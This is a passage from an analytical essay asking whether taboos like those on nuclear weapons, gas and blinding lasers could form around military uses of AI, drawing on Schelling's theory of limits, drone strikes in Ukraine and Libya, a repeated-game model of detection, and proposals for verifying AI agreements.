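Later surveys by the same researchers and Janina Dill found similar attitudes in other scenarios, including a war with Iran, and among the French, British and Israeli publics. All else equal, people preferred conventional weapons. They accepted nuclear weapons when they worked better, but less readily as expected civilian deaths rose.

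Other researchers got different results by changing the questions. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025), a review of this work, describes how Carpenter and Montgomery repeated an earlier experiment but also asked about law and ethics, and found that norms against attacking civilians significantly constrained American opinion. Smetana and Onderco found that Russians would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area, where the usual objection about civilian deaths hardly applies. In a survey reported by UMass Amherst, 83 percent of Americans said it should never be legally permissible to launch another nuclear strike on a populated civilian area. But it is easy to agree with a general rule, and the experiments put people in a situation where keeping the rule requires a sacrifice.

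Tannenwald bases her case on how leaders behaved rather than on polls. She argues that the nuclear taboo strengthened deterrence where the enemy could hit back, and also restrained leaders where there was no deterrence. During the Korean War, many members of Eisenhower's administration thought atomic weapons could stop the Chinese counteroffensive, but the president held back because of the likely political damage. One American official observed that world opinion would react quite differently to an atomic attack than to a conventional one with exactly the same military result. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald make the same argument about gas, where they also think the usual account of deterrence is incomplete.

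Leaders have a public reaction to worry about only because other people think the weapon is shameful. That is true even if, as a realist can reply, the worry is just another calculation of self-interest.

The reactions of people in other countries matter too. Schwartz (2024) points to NSC 68, an American strategy paper of 1950, which predicted that Americans would rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union but that people in other countries, particularly in Western Europe, would have more doubts. A poll of Americans can therefore underestimate the stigma that an American president would face.

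Goddard and Larkin think this debate lumps too much together. In "rational" explanations, researchers have combined the damage retaliation would do with the likelihood that an enemy would retaliate. In "normative" ones, they have usually separated a taboo on the weapon itself from the rule against harming civilians, but have neglected how people argue over which norm applies. These differences become important if nuclear weapons get smaller and more accurate. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos with current long-range missiles would kill 3 to 4 million people, while precise low-yield weapons might reduce the toll to as few as 700.

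| Mechanism | Why a leader holds back | Likely effect of small, precise nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Retaliation would do unacceptable damage | Use becomes more likely, because both the attack and the reply may do less damage |
| Credibility | The enemy would really retaliate | Use becomes less likely, because a threat to fire a small weapon is easier to believe |
| Taboo | Any nuclear attack is wrong | Little changes, because the weapon is still nuclear |
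| Protection of civilians | The weapon kills too many of them | Use becomes more likely |
| Argument over norms | Supporters of restraint have prevailed so far | It depends on who wins the argument, for example over whether an attack counts as self-defence |

Whether a moral objection to a weapon lasts depends partly on the reason for it. If people object to the number of civilians the weapon kills, better engineering may remove the objection.

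### Were blinding lasers too easy to give up?

The United States was about to buy a blinding laser weapon when it changed its policy, so the ban on these weapons seems at first to refute the realist. But Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, argues that states gave up very little, because they kept dazzling lasers, which American forces used in Iraq and which could often do the same job. States also knew exactly what they were renouncing.

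Crootof, a law professor, combined her own study of past bans with one by Sean Watts to list twelve factors that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. For example, a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is ineffective, an alternative does the same job, the prohibition is narrow, and others can identify violations. She thinks only one of the twelve, public campaigning, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapon systems, and that the others are irrelevant, inconclusive or count against it. Autonomous weapons can work where no human could survive and react faster than any human could. She groups them with the crossbow and the submarine, which states tried and failed to ban.

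Human Rights Watch, which promoted the laser ban as a model, had acknowledged that autonomous weapons could change warfare far more than lasers would have, and concluded that this made an early ban more urgent. That may well be true, but Crootof's objection was about whether states would agree to a ban, and urgency does not make agreement easier to obtain.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, defends the precedent more directly. She writes on the blog Duck of Minerva that blinding lasers had "considerable military utility" and that several countries had invested in them. She adds that expanding bullets were clearly useful too, and that states gave them up before they were widely used in international wars. These cases show that states sometimes renounce useful weapons. But they don't refute Crootof's point about alternatives, because an army without blinding lasers could fall back on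 dazzlers, and an army without expanding bullets still had ordinary ones. The relevant measure of a weapon's usefulness is how much better it is than the next best alternative.

Crootof proposes regulating autonomous weapons through a new treaty framework, to which states could add rules on matters such as accountability and the spread of the technology. She reasons that states that refuse to ban these weapons may still agree to regulate them.

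### Stigma can make a weapon less useful

A weapon is useful only if somebody has spent money on it, trained soldiers with it and worked out how to fight with it. Stigma can discourage all of these, so it can make a weapon less useful. Both sides of this dispute tend instead to treat a weapon's usefulness as fixed and to measure the effect of stigma against it.

Suppose an army in 1925 has two equally promising new weapons, and the public finds one of them disgusting. Ambitious officers avoid the branch that handles it, and the treasury cuts that branch's budget first. Fifteen years later, a general asks his staff whether the weapon would help him, and they honestly tell him it wouldn't. A historian who reads only their report will conclude that the weapon went unused because it was ineffective, and will miss that stigma had held back its development.

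Gas in Britain went through something like the later stages of this story. The army neglected it, and the air force preferred to spend money on other bombs. In 1942 Hugh Dowding, who had led Fighter Command, drafted an article recommending mustard gas attacks on Germany, and the chiefs of staff made him delete the passage. But Legro attributes the neglect largely to the military's professional preferences. The British case is therefore some evidence that neglect makes a weapon less useful, but weaker evidence that moral stigma causes the neglect.

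A weapon's lack of military value can also lead to stigma, because governments find it easy to condemn a weapon they don't need. If an unused weapon is both despised and ineffective, we can't tell from that alone whether the stigma or the ineffectiveness came first.

Better evidence would come from cases that separate stigma from lack of military use. The flamethrower is a good start, because it did the job gas could have done in the same caves but carried less stigma. Fear of retaliation could also explain why armies used flame rather than gas, since gas might have provoked retaliation elsewhere and flame would not. Budgets could also provide evidence. If spending on a weapon fell after a public campaign but before any test had shown the weapon to be poor, stigma is the likelier cause. If a stigmatized weapon improved sharply and armies soon adopted it, the realist was right that its lack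 of military use had been holding them back.

Stigma may hold back the development of AI weapons less than it held back gas weapons. Nobody outside the armed forces needed better mustard gas bombs, but companies will keep improving image recognition and navigation for civilian customers whatever the public thinks of autonomous weapons. Stigma could still discourage the military work, such as collecting targeting data and training units to use the weapons.

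### What each use of AI would add

In the second premise, the realist treats "many uses of AI" as a single group, though the three main candidates for a taboo offer quite different benefits. We can assess each by asking how it compares with its best alternative, who would gain from it, and how much of that gain would remain once rivals adopted it too.

**AI control of nuclear launch** would mainly save minutes. A country could instead leave the decision to people and own weapons that can survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines at sea. A country with such submarines can wait before it responds, so it would gain little from AI control, but one with a few missiles in known places might feel that it had to fire them quickly or lose them. Automatic retaliation could also make that country's threats more credible, since an enemy could no longer hope to prevent retaliation by killing the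 leaders before they gave the order.

An advantage in speed largely disappears if the rival automates too, and both countries then have less time to discover a false alarm. Both can gain credibility at once, so that advantage does not cancel out in the same way. Still, the best-armed states could probably renounce this use with little military loss. A country with a small and vulnerable arsenal would lose more, and the realist's argument is strongest in that case.

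Armies would lose much more by giving up killing with autonomous weapon systems. The nearest alternative is usually a remotely piloted drone, which needs a working radio link and a pilot with time to respond. A weapon that chooses its own targets could carry on when the enemy jams the link, or when too many targets arrive at once for the available operators. Both rich armies and countries short of soldiers would gain from this.

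If everyone had such weapons, the advantage they gave any one army would shrink, though some benefits would remain, such as keeping its soldiers away from the front. But a state that gave them up alone could be at a serious disadvantage, as a navy would have been if only its submarines had obeyed the rules. So mutual restraint might be bearable, but only if each side could trust the other to keep to it.

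Public opinion is of limited help in answering this question. *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) reports that a 2013 survey by Carpenter found that most Americans, including most of the military personnel who responded, opposed autonomous weapons. The political scientist Michael Horowitz then asked a similar question but told some people to assume that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded that opposition was less firm than it had seemed, but Carpenter disputes his interpretation.

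*Algorithmic Aversion?*, another survey experiment, by Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf, tested which objections to autonomous weapons matter most. According to a summary by the Peace Research Center Prague, people quickly became more supportive of the weapons when told that they would misidentify fewer targets than human-operated ones. Reminders about command responsibility, or about the indignity of being killed by a machine, had little effect on opposition. The center's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a 2026 experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of error, though support was highest in China. The opposition looks much more like concern for civilians than like a taboo, and it could fade as the weapons improve.

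**AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons** may add little for a government whose weapons programme already employs scientists, but a small group without experts could gain more. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much AI increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what other sources, such as the internet, already allow. Uplift may be small for steps that a textbook explains and large for steps where an amateur would otherwise get stuck.

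Most governments would give up no obvious military advantage by forbidding such help to the public. A terrorist would still benefit from it even if another terrorist had it too, and disgrace is unlikely to deter either of them. The burden of restraint would fall on legitimate researchers, whose ordinary questions about dangerous microbes a model might refuse, and on AI companies, which might lose those researchers as customers to a less careful competitor.

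## Can a clear line be drawn through a matter of degree?

Even if states could give up some use of AI without serious disadvantage, they would need to know exactly what they were giving up. The sceptic doubts that anyone could tell them, because there is no single step at which a machine takes over.

### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) treats a limit in war as a bargain between enemies who can't negotiate. Each side has to guess which limit the other will recognise, and if the first guess fails they may not get another. In the Second World War the armies could have settled on many rules about gas, such as using it only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. Schelling thinks some of these rules might have made sense, but unlike "no gas", they all raise questions of how much, where and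 in what circumstances.

Suppose one army privately decides to use gas only in defence, while its enemy decides to use gas only against soldiers. When the first army is attacked in a village, it releases gas, which kills some villagers. The enemy thinks its opponent has abandoned all restraint, and gasses the opponent's troops during its next offensive. The first army now thinks the same about the enemy, and the two are in a gas war even though each has kept its own rule.

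Schelling concludes that unspoken limits have to differ in kind from the alternatives, because enemies can't coordinate on a matter of degree. He suggests a game to test this. Several people sit apart and write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons. They may limit the size of the weapons, the targets, the amount of warning or anything else, but they win a prize only if they all write the same thing. He predicts that few players, if any, will match an elaborate answer. He doesn't claim the game proves which limits would survive a war.

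Small exceptions are unstable for a related reason. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), gives the example of a commander who wants to use only a few nuclear weapons: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" If an enemy airfield is an acceptable target, a bridge soon looks like one too. The other side may also respond far more strongly than the damage would justify, because it has to consider what it would seem to accept by letting a small breach pass.

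People apply the same all-or-nothing thinking to who is fighting. In his Nobel lecture, Schelling said that sending one company of American infantry to help Israel would look like greater participation in a war than sending $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts.

This theory predicts where a limit will fall if one forms, but it gives little reason to expect that one will, as Schelling admitted.

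### The argument from small steps

The sceptic can use Schelling's theory against an AI taboo. If enemies need a difference in kind, and AI takes over decisions by degrees, they have nothing to settle on. The small attack drones of the war in Ukraine show how this might happen:

1. A pilot watches the drone's camera and steers it into the target.
2. The pilot marks a target, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself.
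3. Someone sends the drone to an area with a type of target to look for, and the drone finds one and attacks it.
4. The drone chooses which people to attack.

Radio jamming gives both armies a reason to keep making their drones more autonomous. If the radio link drops in the final seconds, the pilot loses the target, so it helps if the drone can keep tracking it on its own. The Kyiv Independent compares this to the focus tracking on an ordinary digital camera. Both sides now use such tracking routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, and the Ukrainian defence ministry reported in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. If jamming also stops the pilot from finding a target, the obvious remedy is to let the drone search for one.

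On 6 July 2026 Russian operators sent about six drones without radio links towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Software on one drone chose its target, most likely the propane tanks. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

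Experts disagree about how autonomous this drone's targeting was. Bondar described it as fully autonomous. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons expert writing in Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), called it a "less comprehensive" form of autonomous targeting, because people had picked the petrol station and the software had picked only the final aim point. Both descriptions are reasonable. A petrol station can be seen as a large target or a small area, so the strike falls somewhere between a person marking a target and software searching for one.

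It is also hard to say when drones in the war began to choose targets for themselves. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that drones still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Yet McAuliffe writes that Russia had reportedly fielded a fully autonomous model, the V2U, early that year.

Moving to attacks on people could also require only a small technical change. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian report on the New York Times investigation of the strike, explains that developers can train such systems to recognise categories like "military truck" or "person". An army might only need to change the category. Telling a soldier from a civilian is much harder than recognising a person, but an army that didn't care about the difference wouldn't need to tell them apart.

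The sceptic's argument is then:

1. Each step differs only a little from the one before it.
2. People treat a step as a breach only if it looks very different from the one before it.
3. So people will treat none of the steps as a breach, and restraint will disappear gradually.

The same reasoning could apply to a nuclear launch decision, or to a chatbot that gives slightly more help with a pathogen each year.

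As logic, the claim that no clear line can be drawn through a matter of degree would be a version of the ancient puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Many small differences can still add up to a large one, so someone can accept a piloted drone without having to accept one that hunts people on its own.

But the sceptic is predicting what people will do, and people do get used to things. The first premise is roughly true of the technology, even if the last step looks large to anyone who considers its morality. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which is false if people can agree to stop at a step that looks much like the one before it, and then keep to the agreement.

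### Lines that people made

Small nuclear weapons are the obvious test. If people could object only to a big jump in destruction, they should have accepted nuclear weapons no more powerful than a large conventional bomb. Many officials wanted people to accept them. In the 1960s the strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *Escalation and Nuclear Option* that using nuclear weapons on the battlefield was at least as likely to check a war as to expand it. He thought that people who insisted on the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons paid too little attention to the enemy's intentions.

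Supporters of the line defended it even where crossing it might have done little direct harm. Schelling gives three examples. The neutron bomb would have killed people by radiation with comparatively little blast, and its opponents argued that because its use would be easy to excuse, it would make other nuclear weapons easier to use. Plans to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions failed mainly because they would have accustomed the world to them. A proposal in the 1970s would have generated clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns, but American arms controllers and energy analysts rejected it without argument.

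People who disliked the line could try to weaken it in the same way. Schelling had pointed out that a government wanting more freedom to use nuclear weapons should start using nuclear explosives to move earth, especially in poor countries. Dulles seems to have seen the looming French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 partly as a chance to make atomic bombs acceptable. If people can strengthen or weaken a line in this way, it is at least partly something they made.

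The sceptic can fairly reply that a bomb of any size either gets its energy from a nuclear reaction or doesn't. This physical difference in kind already existed, and people only had to decide that it mattered. Schelling partly agrees. He thinks a limit usually has to attach to something distinctive, but that its authority comes from what each side expects of the other.

Legal ages and speed limits have even less basis in nature. People don't gain good judgment overnight when they turn eighteen, and driving one kilometre an hour over the limit is barely more dangerous than driving at it. Legislators picked a number, and most people accept that they had to. But courts and police enforce these numbers, and many drivers still treat the speed limit as slightly higher than the sign says.

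Governments can sometimes maintain an arbitrary numerical limit without a court. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an export arrangement that 35 governments follow, applies its strictest rules to anything that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, as the Hindustan Times notes. A missile that can carry 490 kilograms barely differs from one that can carry 500. But these governments could discuss the figure in advance, and Schelling's argument that limits need a difference in kind applies mainly to enemies who can't. He thought negotiators with enough time could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere.

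So the second premise is false as it stands. People can treat an ordinary-looking step as a breach if they have agreed beforehand that it counts as one. The sceptic can still make a weaker but serious claim, that people won't agree on a line for AI in time.

Such a line would have to be simple, because soldiers have to apply it under pressure and a long list of exceptions is too much to convey when each side infers the rule from the other's conduct. It would also have to be public, so that each side knows that the other knows it. A line of latitude, for example, has no military meaning but can serve as a limit because it is on everybody's map.

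People also need a reason not to move the line when moving it slightly would be convenient. For nuclear weapons, one reason is that there is no obvious place to stop afterwards. Another is the record of non-use. When President Johnson said in 1964 that no nation had used the bomb for "19 peril-filled years", he was treating those years as something valuable that one attack would destroy. A new line for AI has no such record, so its defenders would have to rely on the first reason. They would have to persuade armies that a machine allowed to target soldiers would soon be targeting men near a weapons depot.

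### Four places to draw a line

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council proposed three properties of a good red line. Clarity means that the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means that violations do severe harm and plainly offend against accepted norms. Universality means that the line applies in the same way across contexts, places and times.

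Automatic missile defences on warships make a clear line hard to draw. Once the crew has switched the system on, it detects incoming missiles by radar and shoots at them without further approval, because there may be only seconds before impact. Few people find this shameful. A line that forbids such systems will be hard to defend, so it should allow them without also allowing a drone to hunt people.

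**Who decides.** Suppose the rule is that a person must make the decision to attack. The ship's captain decided to switch the system on, but the system selected the target. If switching it on is enough, then sending a drone to look for targets around a petrol station is probably enough too, and the rule forbids very little. If it isn't enough, using the ship's system breaks the rule. States have not agreed on an answer. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that the usual terms for a person's role, such as "human in the loop" (the system can't act until a person approves the specific action), are not universally agreed legal categories. States could exempt weapons that shoot only at missiles, but that exemption would depend on the target rather than on who decides.

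A rule could instead say that machines may not choose people as targets. The ship clearly complies as long as it shoots only at missiles. If it shoots at an aircraft with a pilot, someone has to decide whether the target is the aircraft or the pilot. A broad version of the rule would protect every vehicle with people inside, and armies that want drones to find tanks would resist it. A narrow version, covering only weapons that look for human beings, is much easier to state. But it would have allowed the Zaporizhzhia strike, since the software was apparently looking for propane tanks. Other rules about attacking civilian places would have to cover that strike.

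One option is to draw the line by what a system can do, and forbid any weapon that is able to select and attack targets alone. A ship's weapon system with that ability would break the rule even if the crew always kept it on manual control. Ability is also a poor guide when it depends on software, because a drone that finds its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that needs a person to mark it. The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed American jet, has switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight.

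Capability lines have the advantage that someone can test a system before it hurts anyone. Partly for this reason, AI companies set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds these thresholds largely qualitative. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies a real concern about biological weapons but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. The paper also argues that a capability is a source of risk rather than a risk in itself, because the harm depends on who uses it and how well the target can defend itself.

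**What results.** The last option is to forbid outcomes. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether an event could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must assess such risks and publish how they will reduce them, but the thresholds don't prohibit anything. In the ship's case, a ban based on similar thresholds would not be broken until the system shot down an airliner. The violation would then be clear, but the ban would not have protected the passengers. Applying it beforehand would require predicting how likely the disaster is, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on how to do that for AI.

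With a rule about results, it is also hard to explain what is wrong with the machine. Fifty deaths are just as bad if a human pilot causes them, so people would feel disgust at massacres in general. The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia would fall far below the threshold.

| Line drawn by | Clarity | Obvious unacceptability | Universality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Poor until states settle what counts as a decision | High when the victims are people, low when the target is a missile | Poor, because defensive systems need an exception |
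| What is targeted | Good for people on foot, doubtful for crewed vehicles | High | Good for weapons; no help with a chatbot's advice |
| What the system can do | Poor where new software changes the ability | Low, since an unused ability hurts nobody | Poor, because ordinary products keep gaining the same abilities |
| What results | Good afterwards, poor beforehand | High | Good, but it covers harm without AI too |

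For weapons, the narrow rule about targets works best. If people played Schelling's game with autonomous weapons instead of nuclear ones, more of them would probably match on "machines may not choose people to kill" than on any rule about software or degrees of supervision. That rule also allows the ship's defence without a special exception. The council's list includes a similar rule, a ban on AI systems physically attacking humans, but adds a possible exemption for authorised military use under the laws of war, which in a war could cover most of what the ban was supposed to prevent.

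Not every breach has to be obviously unacceptable, though. Any line through a matter of degree will forbid a few things that look harmless. A nuclear depth charge exploding far out at sea might kill fewer people than an ordinary air raid, but making an exception for it would weaken the line against nuclear weapons. It is enough that the typical breach is appalling and that people understand why they shouldn't bargain over the rest.

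None of this applies easily to AI help with weapons of mass destruction, where there is no identifiable target. The council concedes that such help is hard to define, because what counts as effective depends on the user's intentions and prior knowledge.

Armies in Ukraine have already made it hard to restore a rule that a person must mark every target. A rule against drones selecting people as targets would require these armies to give up less of what they have come to rely on, but it will also become harder to adopt if they start training drones to look for soldiers.

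## Can a norm hold when breaches cannot be seen?

Soldiers could follow a rule that machines may not choose people to kill. But an army that broke the rule would face no disgrace unless outsiders could establish that an attack took place, who carried it out, and whether a machine or a person chose the targets.

A nuclear explosion is obvious, but after a cyber attack it is often hard to establish who did it. With an autonomous weapon, the machine's role is usually the hardest thing to establish, because the damage looks the same whether a person or the machine made the decisions. Even when a drone has no radio link, as in the Zaporizhzhia strike, experts can disagree about how much its software decided.

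### The drone in Libya

In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts issued a report on the war in Libya, and a short passage in it made news around the world. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová on the Red Cross website, reprints the passage. The passage describes fighting in 2020, when forces of the UN-backed government, with Turkish equipment, drove the commander Khalifa Haftar's troops back from Tripoli. The panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone made by the Turkish company STM. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon system and said such systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

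The panel reported that attacks took place and which side carried them out, but it did not establish that a machine had decided to attack anyone. It wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons had struck the convoys and soldiers, so it did not tie any particular attack to the Kargu-2. Even a drone that can attack without a radio link may have had one, with a pilot watching. The panel also did not say that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone. It mentioned "significant casualties", which James Vincent, a journalist at The Verge whose analysis Rešlová also reprints, took to mean casualties among Haftar's forces. In the original paragraph, the words seem to refer to those forces' air-defence systems.

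The press noticed the passage at the end of May. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said it wasn't clear whether any soldiers had died, but that the experts implied they probably had. The headline of Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* added "with no human input". Other coverage was more careful. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) noted that the panel had not specified whether anyone was killed, and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) described only a "possible use" of autonomous weapons.

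STM denied that the drone could carry out autonomous strikes, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Yet the company had advertised the drone's machine learning software as able to respond to moving targets, including people. A manufacturer has reasons to exaggerate what its product can do in a brochure and to play it down after a scandal, so neither statement is strong evidence of what the drone could do.

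Specialists read the same passage differently. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies unconventional weapons, told The Verge it "heavily implies" that machine learning systems were used in the attack. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said people did not necessarily know that it had been. He added that the fighting involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which made it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Kallenborn expected such uncertainty to persist, because a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually."

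Even a full account of the attack in Libya might not have settled the argument, because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Israel's Harpy, a weapon from the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dive onto any air-defence radar it detects. Some people consider it autonomous and others don't, and those who do would see nothing new in the Libyan attack.

A government that wanted to condemn the attack would have had to accuse the Libyan forces, or Turkey, of something it could not prove. The problem continued after that war. In November 2026, after the latest conference on the CCW, A News reported that public information still does not always show how far people were involved in individual attacks.

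### How often does a breach have to be caught?

A norm can survive some undetected breaches. A simple repeated game with invented numbers illustrates roughly how many.

Two states each hold back from some military use of AI. Five quantities matter:

- **b** is what each state gains from mutual restraint in a year.
- **g** is the extra gain from one secret breach.
- **d** is how much a state values next year's benefits compared with this year's. If d is 0.9, a benefit of 10 next year is worth 9 today.
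- **p** is the probability that the rival detects a breach and makes an accusation.
- **q** is the probability that the rival accuses a state that has done nothing wrong.

Any accusation, true or false, ends restraint for good, and after that neither state receives b.

A state that keeps the rule receives b this year. With probability 1 − q, nobody falsely accuses it and it is in the same position next year. If V is the total value of this arrangement, then V = b + d(1 − q)V, so V = b/(1 − d + dq).

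Now suppose the state cheats once. It gains g immediately, but the probability that restraint ends this year rises from q to p. The extra risk is p − q, and what the state risks losing is the future value of restraint, dV. Cheating therefore costs d(p − q)V on average. Restraint pays if the gain is no larger than this cost:

g ≤ d(p − q)b/(1 − d + dq)

If d is 0.9 and a breach is worth two years of restraint (g = 2b), then restraint is worth 10b in total when there are no false accusations. The expected loss from a breach is 9bp, which equals the gain of 2b when p is about 22 percent. With a 5 percent chance of a false accusation each year, p has to be about 37 percent for the loss to equal the gain.

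| Chance of a false accusation each year | Total value of restraint | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10b | 22% |
| 5% | 6.9b | 37% |
| 10% | 5.3b | 52% |
| 20% | 3.6b | 82% |
| Above about 26% | Under 3b | No rate is high enough |

A norm can therefore hold without near-perfect detection. If there were no false accusations, rivals could miss more than three-quarters of breaches and a state would still be better off not cheating. But false accusations make restraint less valuable, because it probably won't last, and leave an honest state less to gain from its honesty. If the chance of a false accusation were 5 percent a year, two states that never cheat would keep up their restraint for only about twenty years on average.

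Libya shows that a forbidden use of autonomous weapons is unlikely to be detected because it looks like a permitted one. If governments respond by accepting weaker evidence, such as a sales brochure, they will catch more violators but also accuse more innocent states.

Real states have more options than the two in this game, such as asking for an explanation or responding to a suspected breach with a limited penalty. These options make mistakes less harmful but also make cheating less risky. With these numbers, even certain detection and no false accusations would not prevent a breach worth more than 9b, and a breach that could win a war may well be worth that much.

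### Sealed records and inspections

If outsiders can't see whether a machine decided, an army could keep evidence that a person did. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a sealed record of every attack by a remotely operated weapon. Altmann, a physicist, returned to the idea eleven years later. The scheme that Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, describes would work as follows:

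1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The weapon records when it fired.
2. A computer turns each record into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. The army keeps the records. The hashes go into a "glass box", a device whose design is public, and an international organisation collects them.
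4. Immediately after the attack, the control station also sends its code to the weapon. The code's presence there shows that the two were in contact at the time.
5. Months later, the organisation picks some attacks, either at random or because something looked suspicious, and asks for the original records. If they produce the same hashes, nobody has changed them since.

Altmann suggests two grounds for suspicion: a reaction that seems too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the army could plausibly have operators for. He thinks the extra cost would be negligible, since armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks.

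A matching hash shows that a record is unaltered, but not that the operator thought about the decision. An operator who approves every target the software suggests could leave a perfect record. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to have enough information to judge without relying on the machine's assessment, but a video of hands on a console is weak evidence of judgment. An army could also fly weapons it never registered.

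Radio jamming creates another difficulty. If the enemy jams the link after a pilot properly selects a target, the code never reaches the drone, and the records of an honest attack look like those of a forbidden one. In the game, jamming raises q. Altmann acknowledges that the scheme still needs testing and a systematic study of possible ways to cheat.

Altmann thinks it is practically impossible to inspect the weapon before it is used, though this would be better in principle because it might prevent a forbidden attack. Armies would regard an examination of their control software as far too intrusive, and they could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left. A complete ban on armed drones would be much easier to check, because bomb bays and mounting points are visible from outside, but around 40 countries already have such drones.

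Inspectors might do better at test sites. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing under full autonomous control, which would be difficult to hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they call for routine inspections of the places where remotely operated weapons are developed, tested and kept. Their argument is more convincing for a fleet of large aircraft than for small drones in wartime, when an army can test new software in combat.

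### Watching the computers

Other researchers propose monitoring the computers that companies use to develop and run large AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what a data centre is doing. Security features built into chips could log the chips' activity. Separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips, or measure physical signs of activity such as electricity use. The other three methods rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage.

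In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a larger-scale version of sealed records, with devices that hash all the information entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand the original data and have a secure facility check it. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

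Much of the technology is unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical checks until research advances substantially, while the methods that rely on people need less preparation. Protected areas inside chips might let a developer prove facts about its work without revealing the model, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also concludes that they need more research before regulators could depend on them.

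These methods also suit some candidate taboos much better than others. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A drone can choose a target with a small onboard computer, and a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches is about procedures inside command posts. Monitoring data centres would reveal little about either.

Verification could do more about AI help with weapons of mass destruction, for example by confirming that a company had tested a model for dangerous knowledge before releasing it widely. Checking each answer the model then gives is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds it difficult to verify anything about every use of a model. The most promising approach it identifies is to keep the model in a small number of secure, monitored places, which is no longer possible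 once a developer has published the model's parameters.

### Checks that reveal too much

States that want to prove their innocence may still refuse inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons when doing so could save them enormous sums. Fear of secret cheating alone cannot explain this, because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Something must also keep states from allowing such inspections.

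Their answer is that inspectors learn more than they came to find out. Someone who searches a military base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack the base. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. In their mathematical model, states can always reach a deal if inspections reveal only whether a state is cheating, however tempting it is to cheat. If inspections give away too much else, no level of openness meets both requirements. The model assumes that monitoring can miss violations but never raises false alarms, which would make matters worse.

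Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. They relied almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq was so good at hiding things that the lack of evidence didn't surprise them. The false accusation contributed to the invasion of 2003.

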